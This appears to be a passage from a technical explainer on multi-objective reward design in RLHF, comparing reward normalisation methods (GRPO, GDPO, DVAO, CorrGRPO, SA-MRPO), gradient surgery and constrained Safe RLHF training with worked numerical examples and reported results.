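Standard training uses only $\partial J/\partial\theta$. The policy then exploits errors in the current reward model. Gauthier and colleagues argue that retraining the reward model on the resulting data can reinforce those errors, which they call alignment collapse. In small simulations, collapse was most likely when the reward model was too simple to represent the true reward.

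The remedy adds an approximation of the missing term to the reward. In the simplest version, the correction is proportional to the change in a response's score after the reward model's latest retraining. If the score has just fallen from 5 to 4, the correction lowers the response's reward further, assuming the reward model still scores it too high. In principle, the exact term could also favour responses that raise future scores undeservedly, so the approach depends on new labels to correct the reward model.

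They tested it on a 1-billion-parameter Llama model over 500 rounds, with a frozen language model supplying the preferences. In each round, the policy learned from the best of eight responses. A larger model then compared the final policies' answers to 817 questions from TruthfulQA, a benchmark of common misconceptions:

| Correction | Wins against standard training | Losses | Ties |
|---|---|---|---|
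| Uses the true preferences when choosing responses | 440 | 256 | 121 |
| Estimates the error from successive reward models | 242 | 201 | 374 |

The version with access to the true preferences chose responses using information that standard training lacked, so its larger gain isn't a fair test of the idea. The version that could work in practice won 52.5% of comparisons if each tie counts as half a win. That small advantage doesn't show that the standard policy had collapsed, because the comparison covers only the finished models, not how their quality changed during training.

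## How can several rewards be put on a common scale?

Reinforcement learning exploits whatever a reward leaves out, so developers often add more rewards to cover the gaps. A chat assistant might have one learned reward for helpfulness and another for safety, along with rules that check the format and penalise long answers. The usual method multiplies each reward by a weight and adds the results:

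$$R(x,y) = \sum_k w_k\, r_k(x,y)$$

Training then uses the total as it would any single reward. Even with equal weights, the rewards can differ greatly in how much they influence the policy.

### What a weight controls

Only differences between responses to the same prompt affect the policy gradient. A reward's influence therefore depends on its weight times its spread over those responses. If the rewards are uncorrelated and reward $k$ has a standard deviation of $\sigma_k$, its correlation with the advantage is

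$$\frac{w_k\sigma_k}{\sqrt{\sum_l w_l^2\sigma_l^2}}$$

In *MO-GRPO*, Ichihara, Jinnai and colleagues (2025) proved a version of this for GRPO that also covers correlated rewards. Suppose helpfulness scores have a standard deviation of 3, and 90% of responses earn a format reward of 1 while the rest get 0. The format reward's standard deviation is then 0.3, so with equal weights, helpfulness has a correlation of 0.995 with the summed reward and format has a correlation of 0.10. To have equal influence, the format reward would need 10 times the weight of helpfulness, or about 30 times once 99% of responses have the right format.

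Ichihara and colleagues trained small models to translate English into Japanese using two rewards: BLEURT, a learned measure of translation quality, and a readability score, which varied more. GRPO raised a Llama model's readability from 0.67 to 0.90, but BLEURT fell from 0.65 to 0.60. The model sometimes stopped writing Japanese, and one answer in simple English got a readability score of 0.99. GPT-4o mini, as judge, preferred the trained model to the starting model only 35.6% of the time. When they standardised each reward separately before adding them, it preferred the trained model 68.8% of the time. Separate standardisation also did best with the other two models and in translation into Chinese.

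Even when rewards have the same spread, the policy can improve faster on some than on others, because some are easier to raise. It can raise a length reward on almost every prompt by writing less, so the gradients from different prompts add up. A reward for solving mathematics problems is harder to raise because each kind of problem requires a different improvement. In one of the experiments below, the policy earned nearly the full length reward within about 100 steps, and its accuracy dropped at first.

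### Normalising each reward separately

Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *GDPO*, a paper from NVIDIA, point out a further problem with adding rewards first. Suppose two rewards are each 0 or 1, and the policy gives two responses to a prompt. The table shows their advantages when GRPO standardises the total and when each reward is standardised before adding. (Liu and colleagues compute the standard deviation with a divisor of $n-1$, which gives 0.71 where the earlier examples would give 1.)

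| Total rewards of the two responses | Add, then standardise | Standardise, then add |
|---|---|---|
| 0 and 1 | −0.71, 0.71 | −0.71, 0.71 |
| 0 and 2 | −0.71, 0.71 | −1.41, 1.41 |
| 1 and 2 | −0.71, 0.71 | −0.71, 0.71 |

With GRPO, a response that beats the other on both rewards gets the same advantage as one that beats it on only one. GDPO, short for group reward-decoupled normalisation policy optimisation, keeps the difference. For each response $j$ to prompt $i$, it computes

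$$A_k^{(i,j)} = \frac{r_k^{(i,j)} - \mathrm{mean}_{\text{group}}(r_k)}{\mathrm{std}_{\text{group}}(r_k)}, \qquad A^{(i,j)} = \sum_k w_k A_k^{(i,j)}$$

$$\hat A^{(i,j)} = \frac{A^{(i,j)} - \mathrm{mean}_{\text{batch}}(A)}{\mathrm{std}_{\text{batch}}(A) + \epsilon}$$

The last step keeps advantages from growing as developers add rewards. Without it, five uncorrelated rewards with weights of 1 would give the summed advantage a standard deviation of 2.24. Liu and colleagues report that runs without this step sometimes failed to converge.

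GDPO doesn't recover every distinction that adding loses. Suppose two of three responses earn only the first reward and the third earns only the second, so all the totals are 1. The second reward is then 1 minus the first, so with equal weights the standardised rewards cancel and every advantage is zero, although Liu and colleagues write that GDPO gives these responses non-zero advantages. This isn't obviously a flaw, since equal weights make the two rewards worth the same. The gap between totals of 1 and 2 is also lost whenever one standardises a single reward with those values, so that part of the problem isn't specific to combining rewards.

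### Experiments with computed rewards

Liu and colleagues used only rewards that a program can compute, not rewards learned from preferences. In the tool-calling task, a model had to choose software functions and fill in their arguments. The format reward was 0 or 1, and the correctness reward ranged from −3 to 3. The table shows the average of five runs for each method.

| Model | Method | Accuracy | Correct format |
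|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 1.5 billion | Before training | 17.9% | 4.7% |
| | GRPO | 30.2% | 76.3% |
| | GRPO without dividing by the standard deviation | 29.3% | 0% |
| | GDPO | 32.8% | 80.7% |
| Qwen2.5, 3 billion | Before training | 31.9% | 58.4% |
| | GRPO | 39.2% | 81.6% |
| | GDPO | 40.9% | 82.2% |

The 0% is the most striking result. Dividing by the group's standard deviation doesn't change the balance between two rewards within a group, but it enlarges the updates from groups whose responses differ only in format. Without the division, these updates are small compared with those from groups whose responses differ in correctness. The 1.5-billion-parameter model also rarely produced the right format at first, so it may have had too little signal to learn from.

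The mathematics task had two rewards, each either 0 or 1. One was for a correct answer and the other was for using at most 4,000 tokens. The table shows averages over five benchmarks, and "Overlong" is the percentage of answers above the token limit.

| Model | Accuracy before | GRPO | GDPO | Overlong before | GRPO | GDPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1, 1.5 billion | 51.7 | 51.8 | 55.0 | 63.1 | 4.0 | 2.4 |
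| DeepSeek-R1, 7 billion | 68.0 | 68.3 | 68.8 | 54.2 | 0.9 | 0.2 |
| Qwen3, 4 billion | 71.8 | 70.6 | 70.9 | 33.4 | 1.2 | 0.3 |

GDPO was clearly more accurate only with the smallest model, where GRPO's correctness reward started to decline after about 400 steps. With the other two, its advantage was half a point or less. Both methods lowered all three models' accuracy on the AIME competition, so the length limit hurt performance on hard problems. On programming tasks with three rewards, GDPO passed about as many tests as GRPO but produced fewer overlong answers and fewer programs that crashed.

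None of these comparisons isolates the effect of separate normalisation, because GDPO also adds the batch step. A run of GRPO with the same batch step would have shown how much each change contributed.

### Paying a reward only when another is earned

If a weight expresses a priority, lowering the length weight should reduce the length reward's effect on the policy. But when Liu and colleagues halved the weight for the 7-billion-parameter model, almost nothing changed. This is probably because most of the problems don't need 4,000 tokens, so even a weak incentive eventually brings nearly every answer under the limit.

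They then made the length reward conditional on correctness:

$$\tilde r_{\text{length}} = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if the answer is correct and within the limit} \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

With the ordinary rewards and equal weights, a short wrong answer earns the same total as a long correct one. With the conditional reward, the short wrong answer earns nothing. These are GDPO's results in percent, averaged over the same five benchmarks:

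| Length weight | Ordinary: accuracy | Ordinary: overlong | Conditional: accuracy | Conditional: overlong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 68.8 | 0.2 | 70.4 | 4.9 |
| 0.75 | 68.7 | 0.5 | 70.4 | 12.1 |
| 0.5 | 68.6 | 0.5 | 70.8 | 12.3 |
| 0.25 | 69.3 | 1.6 | 71.2 | 13.8 |

The conditional reward raised accuracy in every case except GRPO at a weight of 1, where it increased the share of overlong answers from 0.9% to 10.7% without improving accuracy. Lowering the weight now steadily relaxed the length limit. However, if every answer to a problem is wrong, none earns the length reward, so nothing discourages long answers.

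In *BalCapRL*, Ye, Saveris and colleagues (2026) applied both ideas to rewards closer to those in preference training. They trained a model to describe images, and an AI judge scored each description for precision, coverage and language quality on continuous scales. The language score counted only if the description was between half and twice as long as a reference description. Without a length rule, descriptions shrank from 131 tokens to 81, possibly because a shorter text contains fewer mistakes. An upper limit alone didn't prevent this, but the two-sided rule gave descriptions of 203 tokens and better scores on all three benchmarks.

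Normalising the rewards separately made a large difference in these runs. The full method raised a 3-billion-parameter model's score on DCScore, a benchmark of correctness and completeness, from 43.3 to 52.0. When the rewards were added before being normalised, the score fell to 38.0, and scores on the other two benchmarks also fell below their starting values. These results are better evidence for preference training than the mathematics results, although the judge applied a detailed rubric rather than learning from comparisons.

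### How separate normalisation changes the trade-off

After separate normalisation, one extra point of reward $k$ is worth about $w_k/\sigma_k$, where the standard deviation $\sigma_k$ differs between prompts. Suppose half of 16 answers to a problem are correct and only one is overlong. The standard deviations are 0.5 for correctness and 0.24 for length, so with equal weights, staying within the length limit is worth 4.1 and being correct only 2.0. If the overlong answer is correct, its advantage is −2.87, while a wrong answer within the limit gets −0.74, even though their weighted rewards were equal before normalisation. This may partly explain GDPO's strong compliance with the length limit.

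Continuous scores can cause a worse distortion, because their spread can be arbitrarily small. Here a helpfulness score varies widely and a safety score hardly at all:

| Helpfulness | Safety | Add, then standardise | Standardise, then add |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.95 | −1.07 | −0.49 |
| 2 | 0.95 | −0.53 | 0.04 |
| 3 | 0.95 | 0.00 | 0.58 |
| 6 | 0.94 | 1.60 | −0.13 |

With separate normalisation, a difference of 0.01 in safety, which could easily be an error in the reward model, makes the policy less likely to give the most helpful answer. *RAGEN-2* (2026) derives a lower bound on the noise in GRPO's gradient that is inversely proportional to the reward variance. If a reward's standard deviation falls tenfold and nothing else changes, this bound rises a hundredfold.

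*Question-Specific Knowledge Graphs for Efficient Visual Reasoning* (2026) applies GDPO and uses the constant $\epsilon$ in the divisor to stabilise rewards that are nearly constant within a group. As with a single reward, this works only if $\epsilon$ is much larger than usual. A value of 0.1 would shrink the safety term for the most helpful answer from −1.73 to −0.07. One could also divide each reward by its own typical spread across the batch, which would put the rewards on a common scale without magnifying tiny differences in one group. The comparisons in this section don't include that option.

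Jiang, Song and colleagues (2026), in *DVAO*, found that GDPO can fail badly. They trained two Qwen3 models on mathematics with rewards for accuracy and length. The table shows average accuracy in percent on five benchmarks:

| Method | 4 billion | 8 billion |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 25.8 | 33.3 |
| Add, then standardise | 39.0 | 46.3 |
| Standardise, then add, without the batch step | 38.8 | 45.4 |
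| GDPO | 13.4 | 14.7 |
| DVAO | 42.2 | 47.5 |

GDPO kept at least 97.8% of answers within the length limit while accuracy fell below its starting level. Jiang and colleagues' results suggest that the batch step caused the drop, since the version without it did well. But every group's advantages already average zero, so the batch step should only multiply all the advantages in a batch by the same number, and an optimiser like Adam cancels most of the effect. Liu and colleagues, however, found that leaving out the step made training less reliable. The collapse may therefore depend on the settings or the code, and it's weak evidence against separate normalisation itself.

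DVAO gives each standardised reward a weight proportional to $w_k\sigma_k$, so a reward that hardly varies has little influence. Multiplying by $\sigma_k$ cancels the earlier division:

$$A_{\text{DVAO}} = \frac{\sum_k w_k\,(r_k - \bar r_k)}{\sum_k w_k\,\sigma_k}$$

DVAO's advantage has the same numerator as GRPO's with a weighted sum, so it restores the designer's trade-off within each prompt and lets rewards with a wide spread dominate again. Only the divisor differs, and it is never smaller than the standard deviation of the total. This prevents very large advantages when two rewards vary in opposite directions and almost cancel.

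### Using correlations to set the size of updates

CorrGRPO also keeps the weighted sum. Hu, Jing and colleagues (2026), in *CorrGRPO*, start from the fact that the variance of a total is the sum of all the covariances between its parts. GRPO's divisor is thus larger when the rewards tend to rise together. But a reward with a wide spread can dominate that sum, so they replace each covariance with a correlation:

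$$A_{\text{CorrGRPO}} = \frac{\sum_k (r_k - \bar r_k)}{\sqrt{\sum_k\sum_l \hat\rho_{kl}} + \epsilon}$$

Here each $r_k$ already includes its weight, and $\hat\rho_{kl}$ is the correlation between rewards $k$ and $l$ within the group, with $\hat\rho_{kk} = 1$. In the paper's example, two rewards have a correlation of 0.98 with each other and 0.11 with a third, whose variance is 91% of the total reward's variance. GRPO divides by 3.94 and CorrGRPO by 2.32, so every advantage in the group is 1.7 times as large under CorrGRPO.

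Hu and colleagues show that CorrGRPO only rescales each prompt's gradient without changing its direction. It therefore doesn't give the smaller rewards more influence over which response ranks highest, and the designer's weights keep their meaning. If an engineer accidentally includes the same reward twice, the larger divisor stops the advantage from doubling.

A tiny reward can still affect the size of the update. In the example with helpfulness and safety, the scores have a correlation of −0.93, which makes the divisor 0.39. The most helpful answer then gets an advantage of 7.8, compared with 3.0 if all four safety scores were equal. The advantage has the right sign, but an irrelevant difference in the safety scores has made the whole group's update 2.6 times as large.

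Hu and colleagues trained programming models on seven computed rewards. The table shows the average percentage of problems solved on four benchmarks:

| Model size | Before training | GRPO | GDPO | CorrGRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion | 23.8 | 26.0 | 26.0 | 28.1 |
| 1.5 billion | 32.5 | 35.6 | 35.4 | 36.4 |
| 3 billion | 41.9 | 43.3 | 43.4 | 45.6 |
| 7 billion | 47.6 | 47.3 | 48.9 | 51.5 |

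CorrGRPO did best at every model size, while GDPO was clearly ahead of GRPO only at 7 billion parameters. In tool calling, CorrGRPO also beat GRPO by about two to three points on average. AgentDojo tests whether agents finish their tasks while resisting malicious instructions. On this benchmark, CorrGRPO's combined score was 89.6% for a 3-billion-parameter model, compared with 60.1% for GRPO, but it scored slightly lower than GRPO for an 8-billion-parameter model.

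It is uncertain how much the correlations contribute to these gains. With a single reward, CorrGRPO's divisor is 1, so it becomes GRPO without the division by the standard deviation. Removing that division may account for part of the improvement, but the programming comparison has no run that tests this. When Hu and colleagues used their divisor in GDPO's batch step, the average fell from 48.9% to 48.2%. That isn't surprising, since the divisor only rescales the whole batch there.

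### Reducing the weight of rewards that are nearly maximal

Neither DVAO nor CorrGRPO asks how much a reward can still improve. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Learn What's Left, Not What's Mastered*, propose SA-MRPO, which keeps GDPO's separate normalisation but lowers a reward's weight as its average approaches the maximum. With $\bar r_k$ as the batch average, they define

$$s_k = \frac{\bar r_k - r_k^{\min}}{r_k^{\max} - r_k^{\min}}, \qquad \tilde w_k = w_k\,(1 - s_k)^{\gamma}$$

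Setting $\gamma = 0$ gives GDPO. In the example with 16 answers, suppose the batch averages match the group's, so $s$ is 0.94 for length and 0.5 for correctness. With $\gamma = 0.75$, the length weight is about a fifth of the correctness weight. With the correctness weight set to 1, the overlong correct answer's advantage rises from −2.87 to 0.19, so training now reinforces that answer.

Wang and colleagues derive the exact point at which this reversal happens. If the two rewards pull a response in opposite directions, the sign changes at

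$$\gamma^* = \frac{\ln \chi}{\ln\big((1-s_2)/(1-s_1)\big)}$$

where reward 1 is closer to its maximum and $\chi$ is the ratio of its original pull to that of reward 2. Here $\chi$ is 3.87 and $\gamma^*$ is 0.65.

On mathematics problems with rewards for correctness, length and sometimes format, SA-MRPO was more accurate than GDPO in 12 of 15 comparisons, each with one training run per method. It also exceeded the length limit more often in 10 comparisons, though never in more than 1.7% of answers. A separate test used several training runs of a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model and a stricter length reward. This test also included SAW, which weights each reward by its variation relative to its average.

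| Method | Average accuracy | Average tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 47.8% | 2,212 |
| GDPO | 42.6% | 487 |
| DVAO | 40.0% | 508 |
| SAW | 47.4% | 855 |
| SA-MRPO, $\gamma = 0.75$ | 49.9% | 856 |

SA-MRPO's answers were much longer than GDPO's, so part of its seven-point lead comes from putting less pressure on length. The comparison with SAW is fairer because the lengths match, but the 2.5-point lead is close to the variation between runs. Unlike in Jiang and colleagues' experiments, GDPO didn't collapse here, and it scored higher than DVAO.

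Wang and colleagues also tested the methods with faulty rewards by setting the length reward to zero for about 30% of a 3-billion-parameter model's responses, chosen arbitrarily. With clean rewards, training had raised correctness by 10 to 12 points. The faults reduced that gain by 10.2 points for DVAO, 5.9 for GDPO and 2.1 for SA-MRPO with $\gamma = 0.75$. DVAO's drop makes sense because random errors widen a reward's spread, and DVAO gives more weight to rewards with a wider spread. They ran each method only once.

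SA-MRPO can't be applied directly to Bradley–Terry scores in preference training, because its formula needs a minimum and a maximum for each reward and these scores have neither. One could instead use the bounded reward described earlier, the probability of beating a fixed comparison response. Its average might still never approach 1, either because the comparison response is very good or because people disagree about which answer is better. SA-MRPO would then keep giving a high weight to a reward that the policy can no longer raise.

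## What can be done when objectives conflict?

Rewards can conflict even when they are on a common scale. A full answer to a dangerous request, for example, is more helpful but less safe than a refusal. No policy can be best at both, so training has to reach some compromise, and trying to reach it can itself cause instability.

### Which compromises fixed weights can reach

One policy dominates another if it is at least as good on every objective and better on at least one. A policy is Pareto optimal if no other policy dominates it.

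Suppose a policy must always give the same response to a prompt, and the three possible responses score (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.4, 0.4) for helpfulness and safety. All three are Pareto optimal. If the two scores are weighted by $w$ and $1-w$ and added, the totals are $w$, $1-w$ and 0.4. One of the first two totals is always at least 0.5, so no weights select the third response. *Traversing Pareto Optimal Policies* (2024) gives a similar example for policies that can't choose at random.

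Language models choose responses at random, so a policy can give each of the first two responses half the time. This policy averages 0.5 on both objectives, which beats the third response. Random choice makes the set of achievable averages convex, meaning that it contains the whole line between any two of its points. *Learning Pareto Set for Multi-Objective Continuous Robot Control* (2024) explains that when the set is convex, every Pareto-optimal policy is the best one for some choice of weights.

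Finding those weights can still be hard, because nearly all the compromises can lie within a narrow range. Without the KL penalty, all mixtures of the first two responses tie at $w = 0.5$, while the first response alone is best at 0.51. The penalty breaks the tie. If $\beta = 0.05$ and the reference model gives only these two responses, equally often, the best policy gives the first one 50% of the time at $w = 0.5$, 60% at 0.51, 88% at 0.55 and 98% at 0.6.

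The result also applies to the set of all possible policies, but a neural network can represent only some of them, and the average scores of those policies need not form a convex set. One alternative to a weighted sum is the Tchebycheff method, which minimises the largest weighted shortfall from an ideal score. With an ideal of (1, 1) and equal weights, it selects the third response above. *GraphAllocBench* (2026) reports that a smooth version of this method works better than weighted sums on non-convex sets, but still has difficulty when the set of best compromises also has gaps.

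### When gradients point in different directions

Suppose the gradients of two objectives are $g_1 = (10, 0)$ and $g_2 = (-0.6, 0.8)$. A small step in direction $d$ changes objective $i$ by about $g_i \cdot d$ times the step size. A step along the sum of the gradients, $(9.4, 0.8)$, therefore changes the first objective by $+94$ and the second by $-5$, times the step size. Scaling both gradients to length 1 first makes the sum $(0.4, 0.8)$, and a small step in that direction improves both objectives.

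The cosine of the angle between the gradients is −0.6 in both cases. At this angle, following their sum harms the second objective only if the first gradient is more than 1.67 times as long as the second, so whether the conflict does harm depends on the gradients' relative lengths. Normalising each reward separately helps only indirectly, because it equalises the spread of the rewards, not the lengths of their gradients.

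Another method, multiple-gradient descent, follows the shortest weighted average of the gradients. If any direction improves every objective, this one does, and it improves them all at the same rate if every gradient has a positive weight. In the example the direction is $(0.06, 0.75)$, so the shorter gradient largely determines the update. In *Gradient-Adaptive Policy Optimization*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025) first scale the gradients to length 1. They trained a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model with learned rewards for helpfulness and harmlessness, using only the last layer's gradients to choose the weights. Safe RLHF, one of their baselines, puts a limit on harm.

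| Method | Helpfulness score | Harmlessness score | Harmless responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 2.33 | 1.78 | 69.2% |
| PPO, helpfulness only | 9.52 | −11.77 | 38.9% |
| PPO, harmlessness only | −7.21 | 13.05 | 99.5% |
| Safe RLHF | 5.02 | 1.83 | 68.4% |
| Multiple-gradient descent | 7.34 | 5.94 | 79.6% |
| The same, with gradients scaled to length 1 | 7.48 | 7.92 | 83.8% |

Scaling the gradients mostly improved harmlessness here. On a second dataset, it raised both scores by more than 1.5 points.

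### Gradient surgery

Gradient surgery removes the part of one gradient that opposes another. If $g_1 \cdot g_2 < 0$, the standard version, PCGrad, replaces each gradient by

$$g_1' = g_1 - \frac{g_1 \cdot g_2}{\lVert g_2 \rVert^2}\,g_2, \qquad g_2' = g_2 - \frac{g_1 \cdot g_2}{\lVert g_1 \rVert^2}\,g_1$$

and follows $g_1' + g_2'$. In the example, $g_1' = (6.4, 4.8)$ and $g_2' = (0, 0.8)$. Their sum improves the first objective by 64 and the second by 0.64. Neither gets worse, but a gradient ten times as long has gained a hundred times as much. *Tackling Failure Modes of PINNs and PIKANs Using Conflict-Free Gradients* (2026), which studies networks that solve physical equations, derives this quadratic dependence in general. If both gradients already have length 1 and a cosine of $c$, the two projections add up to $(1-c)(g_1+g_2)$. Surgery then only lengthens the step, so for two objectives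 scaling does most of the work.

The projection also treats the objectives alike, whereas *Gradient Surgery for Safe LLM Fine-Tuning* (2025) projects only the gradient of the user's task and leaves the safety gradient unchanged. *MCPDisCo* (2026) notes that the geometry holds for infinitely small steps and exact gradients, so neither version guarantees progress in practice.

In *Advancing General-Purpose Reasoning Models with Modular Gradient Surgery*, Cai, Liang and colleagues (2026) applied gradient surgery to reinforcement learning in several domains. A checker scored mathematics answers, and a reward model learned from preferences scored chat responses. When the model was trained on one domain after the other, as in Nemotron-Cascade, it lost some of its earlier skill and gained less in the second stage. Mixing the domains in each batch produced conflicting gradients. Even when 90% of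 the prompts were mathematics, the model did worse at mathematics than one trained on mathematics alone.

Their method computes one gradient per domain and applies PCGrad separately to each module, such as the attention block of one layer. Surgery on the whole gradient can discard useful updates in modules where the domains agree. The table gives average scores over eleven benchmarks:

| Model and training domains | Mixing only | Surgery on whole gradient | Surgery per module |
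|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B, mathematics and chat | 25.9 | 30.1 | 30.2 |
| Qwen 7B, mathematics and chat | 40.4 | 44.2 | 44.9 |
| Llama 8B, mathematics, chat and instruction following | 27.3 | 30.3 | 32.6 |

Surgery clearly beat mixing, but applying it separately to each module added much only with three domains. The gains were also uneven. On the Qwen model, the score on one chat benchmark, AlpacaEval, rose from 26.2 to 59.3, which accounts for 3 points of the 4.5-point gain. On the Llama model trained on two domains, the average mathematics score fell slightly, from 34.1 to 33.5.

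### Training under a limit

Gradient surgery provides no way to set how much harm is acceptable. In *Safe RLHF*, Dai, Pan and colleagues (2023) instead maximised helpfulness subject to a limit on harm. They asked labellers to rank responses separately for helpfulness and harmlessness, then trained a reward model $r$ on the helpfulness rankings and a cost model $c$ on the harmlessness rankings.

Comparisons alone can't define the zero point that a cost limit needs. Labellers therefore also marked each response as safe or unsafe, and the cost model's loss includes a term $-\log\sigma(s\,c)$ for each label, with $s = +1$ for unsafe responses and $-1$ for safe ones. This term pushes the cost $c$ above zero for unsafe responses and below zero for safe ones.

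Ideally, every response would have a cost of at most zero. Dai and colleagues considered this too hard to enforce and limited the average instead:

$$\max_\theta\; J_R(\theta) \quad \text{subject to} \quad J_C(\theta) = \mathbb{E}[c(x,y)] + d \le 0$$

where $J_R$ is the expected reward and $d$ sets the strictness. To remove the constraint, one introduces a multiplier $\lambda \ge 0$ and considers

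$$\max_\theta\; \min_{\lambda \ge 0}\; \big[J_R(\theta) - \lambda\, J_C(\theta)\big]$$

If a policy exceeds the limit, $J_C$ is positive, and increasing $\lambda$ lowers the bracketed expression without bound. If the policy stays within the limit, the minimum over $\lambda$ is $J_R$. This rule therefore selects the policy with the highest $J_R$ among those within the limit.

Training alternates between the two variables. The policy takes a PPO step on the combined reward $r - \lambda c$, divided by $1+\lambda$ so that a large multiplier doesn't also lengthen the step. The derivative of the bracket with respect to $\lambda$ is $-J_C$, so minimising it means raising $\lambda$ when the average cost is too high. Safe RLHF updates the logarithm, which keeps $\lambda$ positive and adds a factor of $\lambda$ by the chain rule:

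$$\ln\lambda_{k+1} = \ln\lambda_k + \alpha\,\lambda_k\,J_C(\theta_k)$$

With $\lambda = 1$, $\alpha = 0.01$ and an average cost 2 above the limit, $\lambda$ rises to 1.02.

Over three rounds of training a 7-billion-parameter Alpaca model, the share of responses that labellers marked as harmful fell from 53.1% to 2.5%, and human ratings of helpfulness rose. Each round used new comparisons, and the later rounds added prompts designed to provoke harmful answers, so these improvements can't all be attributed to the multiplier.

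A separate comparison tested seven fixed values of $\lambda$ from 0.01 to 100. The extreme values sacrificed one objective, and values of 1 and 2 did worse than the adaptive multiplier when judged by GPT-4. In theory, the adaptive method ends at a policy that some fixed weight would also make optimal, so its advantage must come from changing the weight during training or from a good fixed value not being among the seven tested.

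The construction extends to more objectives. *Dual Optimal* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) gives each of four traits, including empathy and resistance to flattery, its own multiplier and tolerance.

### Why the policy and the multiplier can oscillate

Li, Ju and Shroff (2026), in *Provable Last-Iterate Convergence for Multi-Objective Safe LLM Alignment via Optimistic Primal-Dual*, use an example with two responses. The first has a reward of 1 and a safety score of −0.7, and the second has a reward of 0 and a safety score of 0.3. The average safety score must be at least zero, so the policy may give the first response with a probability $p$ of at most 0.3. Leaving out the KL penalty, the bracket is

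$$p + \lambda\,(0.3 - p)$$

Its slope in $p$ is $1-\lambda$, so $p$ rises when $\lambda$ is below 1 and falls when $\lambda$ is above 1. The multiplier $\lambda$ rises when $p$ is above 0.3 and falls when $p$ is below 0.3. The only equilibrium is $p = 0.3$ and $\lambda = 1$.

If training starts at $p = 0.4$ and $\lambda = 1$, the policy is over the limit of 0.3, so $\lambda$ rises and $p$ then starts to fall. Because $\lambda$ rises until $p$ is back at 0.3, it is highest at that point and pushes $p$ well below the limit. Then $\lambda$ starts to fall, but $p$ keeps falling until $\lambda$ drops below 1. By the time $p$ has climbed back to 0.3, $\lambda$ is at its lowest, so $p$ overshoots upwards.

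To see whether the swings die out, let $u = p - 0.3$ and $v = \lambda - 1$. With step size $a$ for both variables, one update gives

$$u' = u - a\,v, \qquad v' = v + a\,u, \qquad u'^2 + v'^2 = (1+a^2)(u^2+v^2)$$

The policy and multiplier move farther from their balance point at every step. If the multiplier's update uses the new policy instead of the old one, the swings stop growing but don't shrink. The average policy over many updates does approach the balance point, but engineers deploy the last policy, not the average.

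The KL penalty damps these swings. In the full example, with $\beta = 0.05$ and a reference policy at $p = 0.3$, a calculation near the balance point shows that ordinary updates converge if the step size is below about 0.24. Li and colleagues used a step size of 0.6, and the ordinary method diverged. Smaller steps can therefore prevent the oscillation in this example.

### Optimistic updates

The optimistic primal–dual method adjusts each update using a prediction of the next gradient. In its simplest form, it replaces the gradient $g_t$ by $2g_t - g_{t-1}$. If $p$ was 0.5 at the previous step and is 0.4 now, the excess over the limit has fallen from 0.2 to 0.1. The ordinary update raises $\lambda$ in proportion to 0.1, but the optimistic one uses $2 \times 0.1 - 0.2 = 0$, so $\lambda$ stops rising before $p$ reaches the limit. This table applies both rules to the example without the KL penalty,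 with $a = 0.5$:

| Step | Ordinary $p$ | Ordinary $\lambda$ | Optimistic $p$ | Optimistic $\lambda$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.40 | 1.00 | 0.40 | 1.00 |
| 4 | 0.26 | 1.15 | 0.23 | 1.05 |
| 8 | 0.09 | 0.87 | 0.33 | 0.98 |
| 12 | 0.59 | 0.75 | 0.29 | 1.01 |

Li and colleagues prove that with suitable step sizes, the last policy and multiplier converge to the optimum, with an error that shrinks by a constant factor per step. The theorem assumes that some policy strictly satisfies every limit, that rewards are bounded, and that the reference model gives every response a probability of at least $p_{\min} > 0$. It also requires each update to find the exact best policy among all possible distributions.

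A second result, for policies with trainable weights, guarantees convergence only to a neighbourhood of the optimum. It requires nearly exact updates that use the Fisher matrix, as TRPO does. Language models fit these conditions poorly. A 500-token response whose tokens each have a probability of 0.5 has a probability of about $10^{-151}$, so $p_{\min}$ is tiny. The usual PPO step also doesn't closely approximate the theorem's update.

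In the language-model experiment, Li and colleagues used ordinary PPO updates for the policy and an optimistic update only for the multiplier, so the theorem doesn't cover the algorithm they ran. They trained the Alpaca model with Safe RLHF's learned reward and cost models. To make the ordinary method unstable, they used a learning rate about five times that of Safe RLHF and a multiplier step at least 12 times as large. The optimistic version met the limit and scored higher on both reward and safety. This supports the claim that it tolerates large steps, but not that it gives better models at normal settings.

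### A fixed penalty instead of a multiplier

Pandit, Ganguly and colleagues (2025), in *Certifiable Safe RLHF*, remove the second variable. They keep $\lambda$ fixed and apply the penalty only above the limit:

$$\max_\theta\; J_R(\theta) - \lambda\,\max\{J_C(\theta),\, 0\}$$

In the example with two responses, a fixed $\lambda$ of 2 gives a slope of $+1$ below $p = 0.3$ and $-1$ above it. The policy therefore always moves towards the limit, and because $\lambda$ is fixed, it can't lag behind the policy. With steps of fixed size, the policy will oscillate around the limit, but a lower learning rate makes the oscillations smaller. If $\lambda$ is only 0.5, the slope above the limit is $+0.5$, so $p$ keeps rising past it.

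The theorem states that if rewards lie between $-R_{\max}$ and $R_{\max}$ and $\lambda \ge R_{\max}/\epsilon$, the best policy under this objective exceeds the limit by at most $\epsilon$ and earns at least as much reward as the best policy within the limit. The reward guarantee holds because the policy within the limit incurs no penalty. The proof of the $\epsilon$ bound assumes that this policy scores at least 0, so it beats any policy that exceeds the limit by more than $\epsilon$, which would score below $R_{\max} - \lambda\epsilon \le 0$. That assumption fails if rewards can be negative. $\lambda$ must then be at least $2R_{\max}/\epsilon$, the full range of rewards divided by $\epsilon$.

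The guarantee is also weak at practical settings. The cost model outputs a probability of harm, with a threshold of 0.5. If rewards span 20 points, setting $\lambda = 30$ guarantees only that the average cost is at most 0.67 above the threshold. Any policy meets this bound, because a probability can't exceed 0.5 by more than 0.5.

Pandit and colleagues criticise Lagrangian training because it needs continual adjustment of the multiplier and meets the limit only on average over training. They also argue that Safe RLHF's cost model can score safe responses as harmful, because $k$ responses give $k(k-1)/2$ comparisons but only $k$ safety labels. However, Dai and colleagues' loss includes the labels of both responses in every comparison, so the number of label terms grows in proportion to the number of comparisons. With that loss, the safe response that becomes "unsafe" in Pandit and colleagues'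 worked example would end up with a cost of −0.45, which classifies it as safe.

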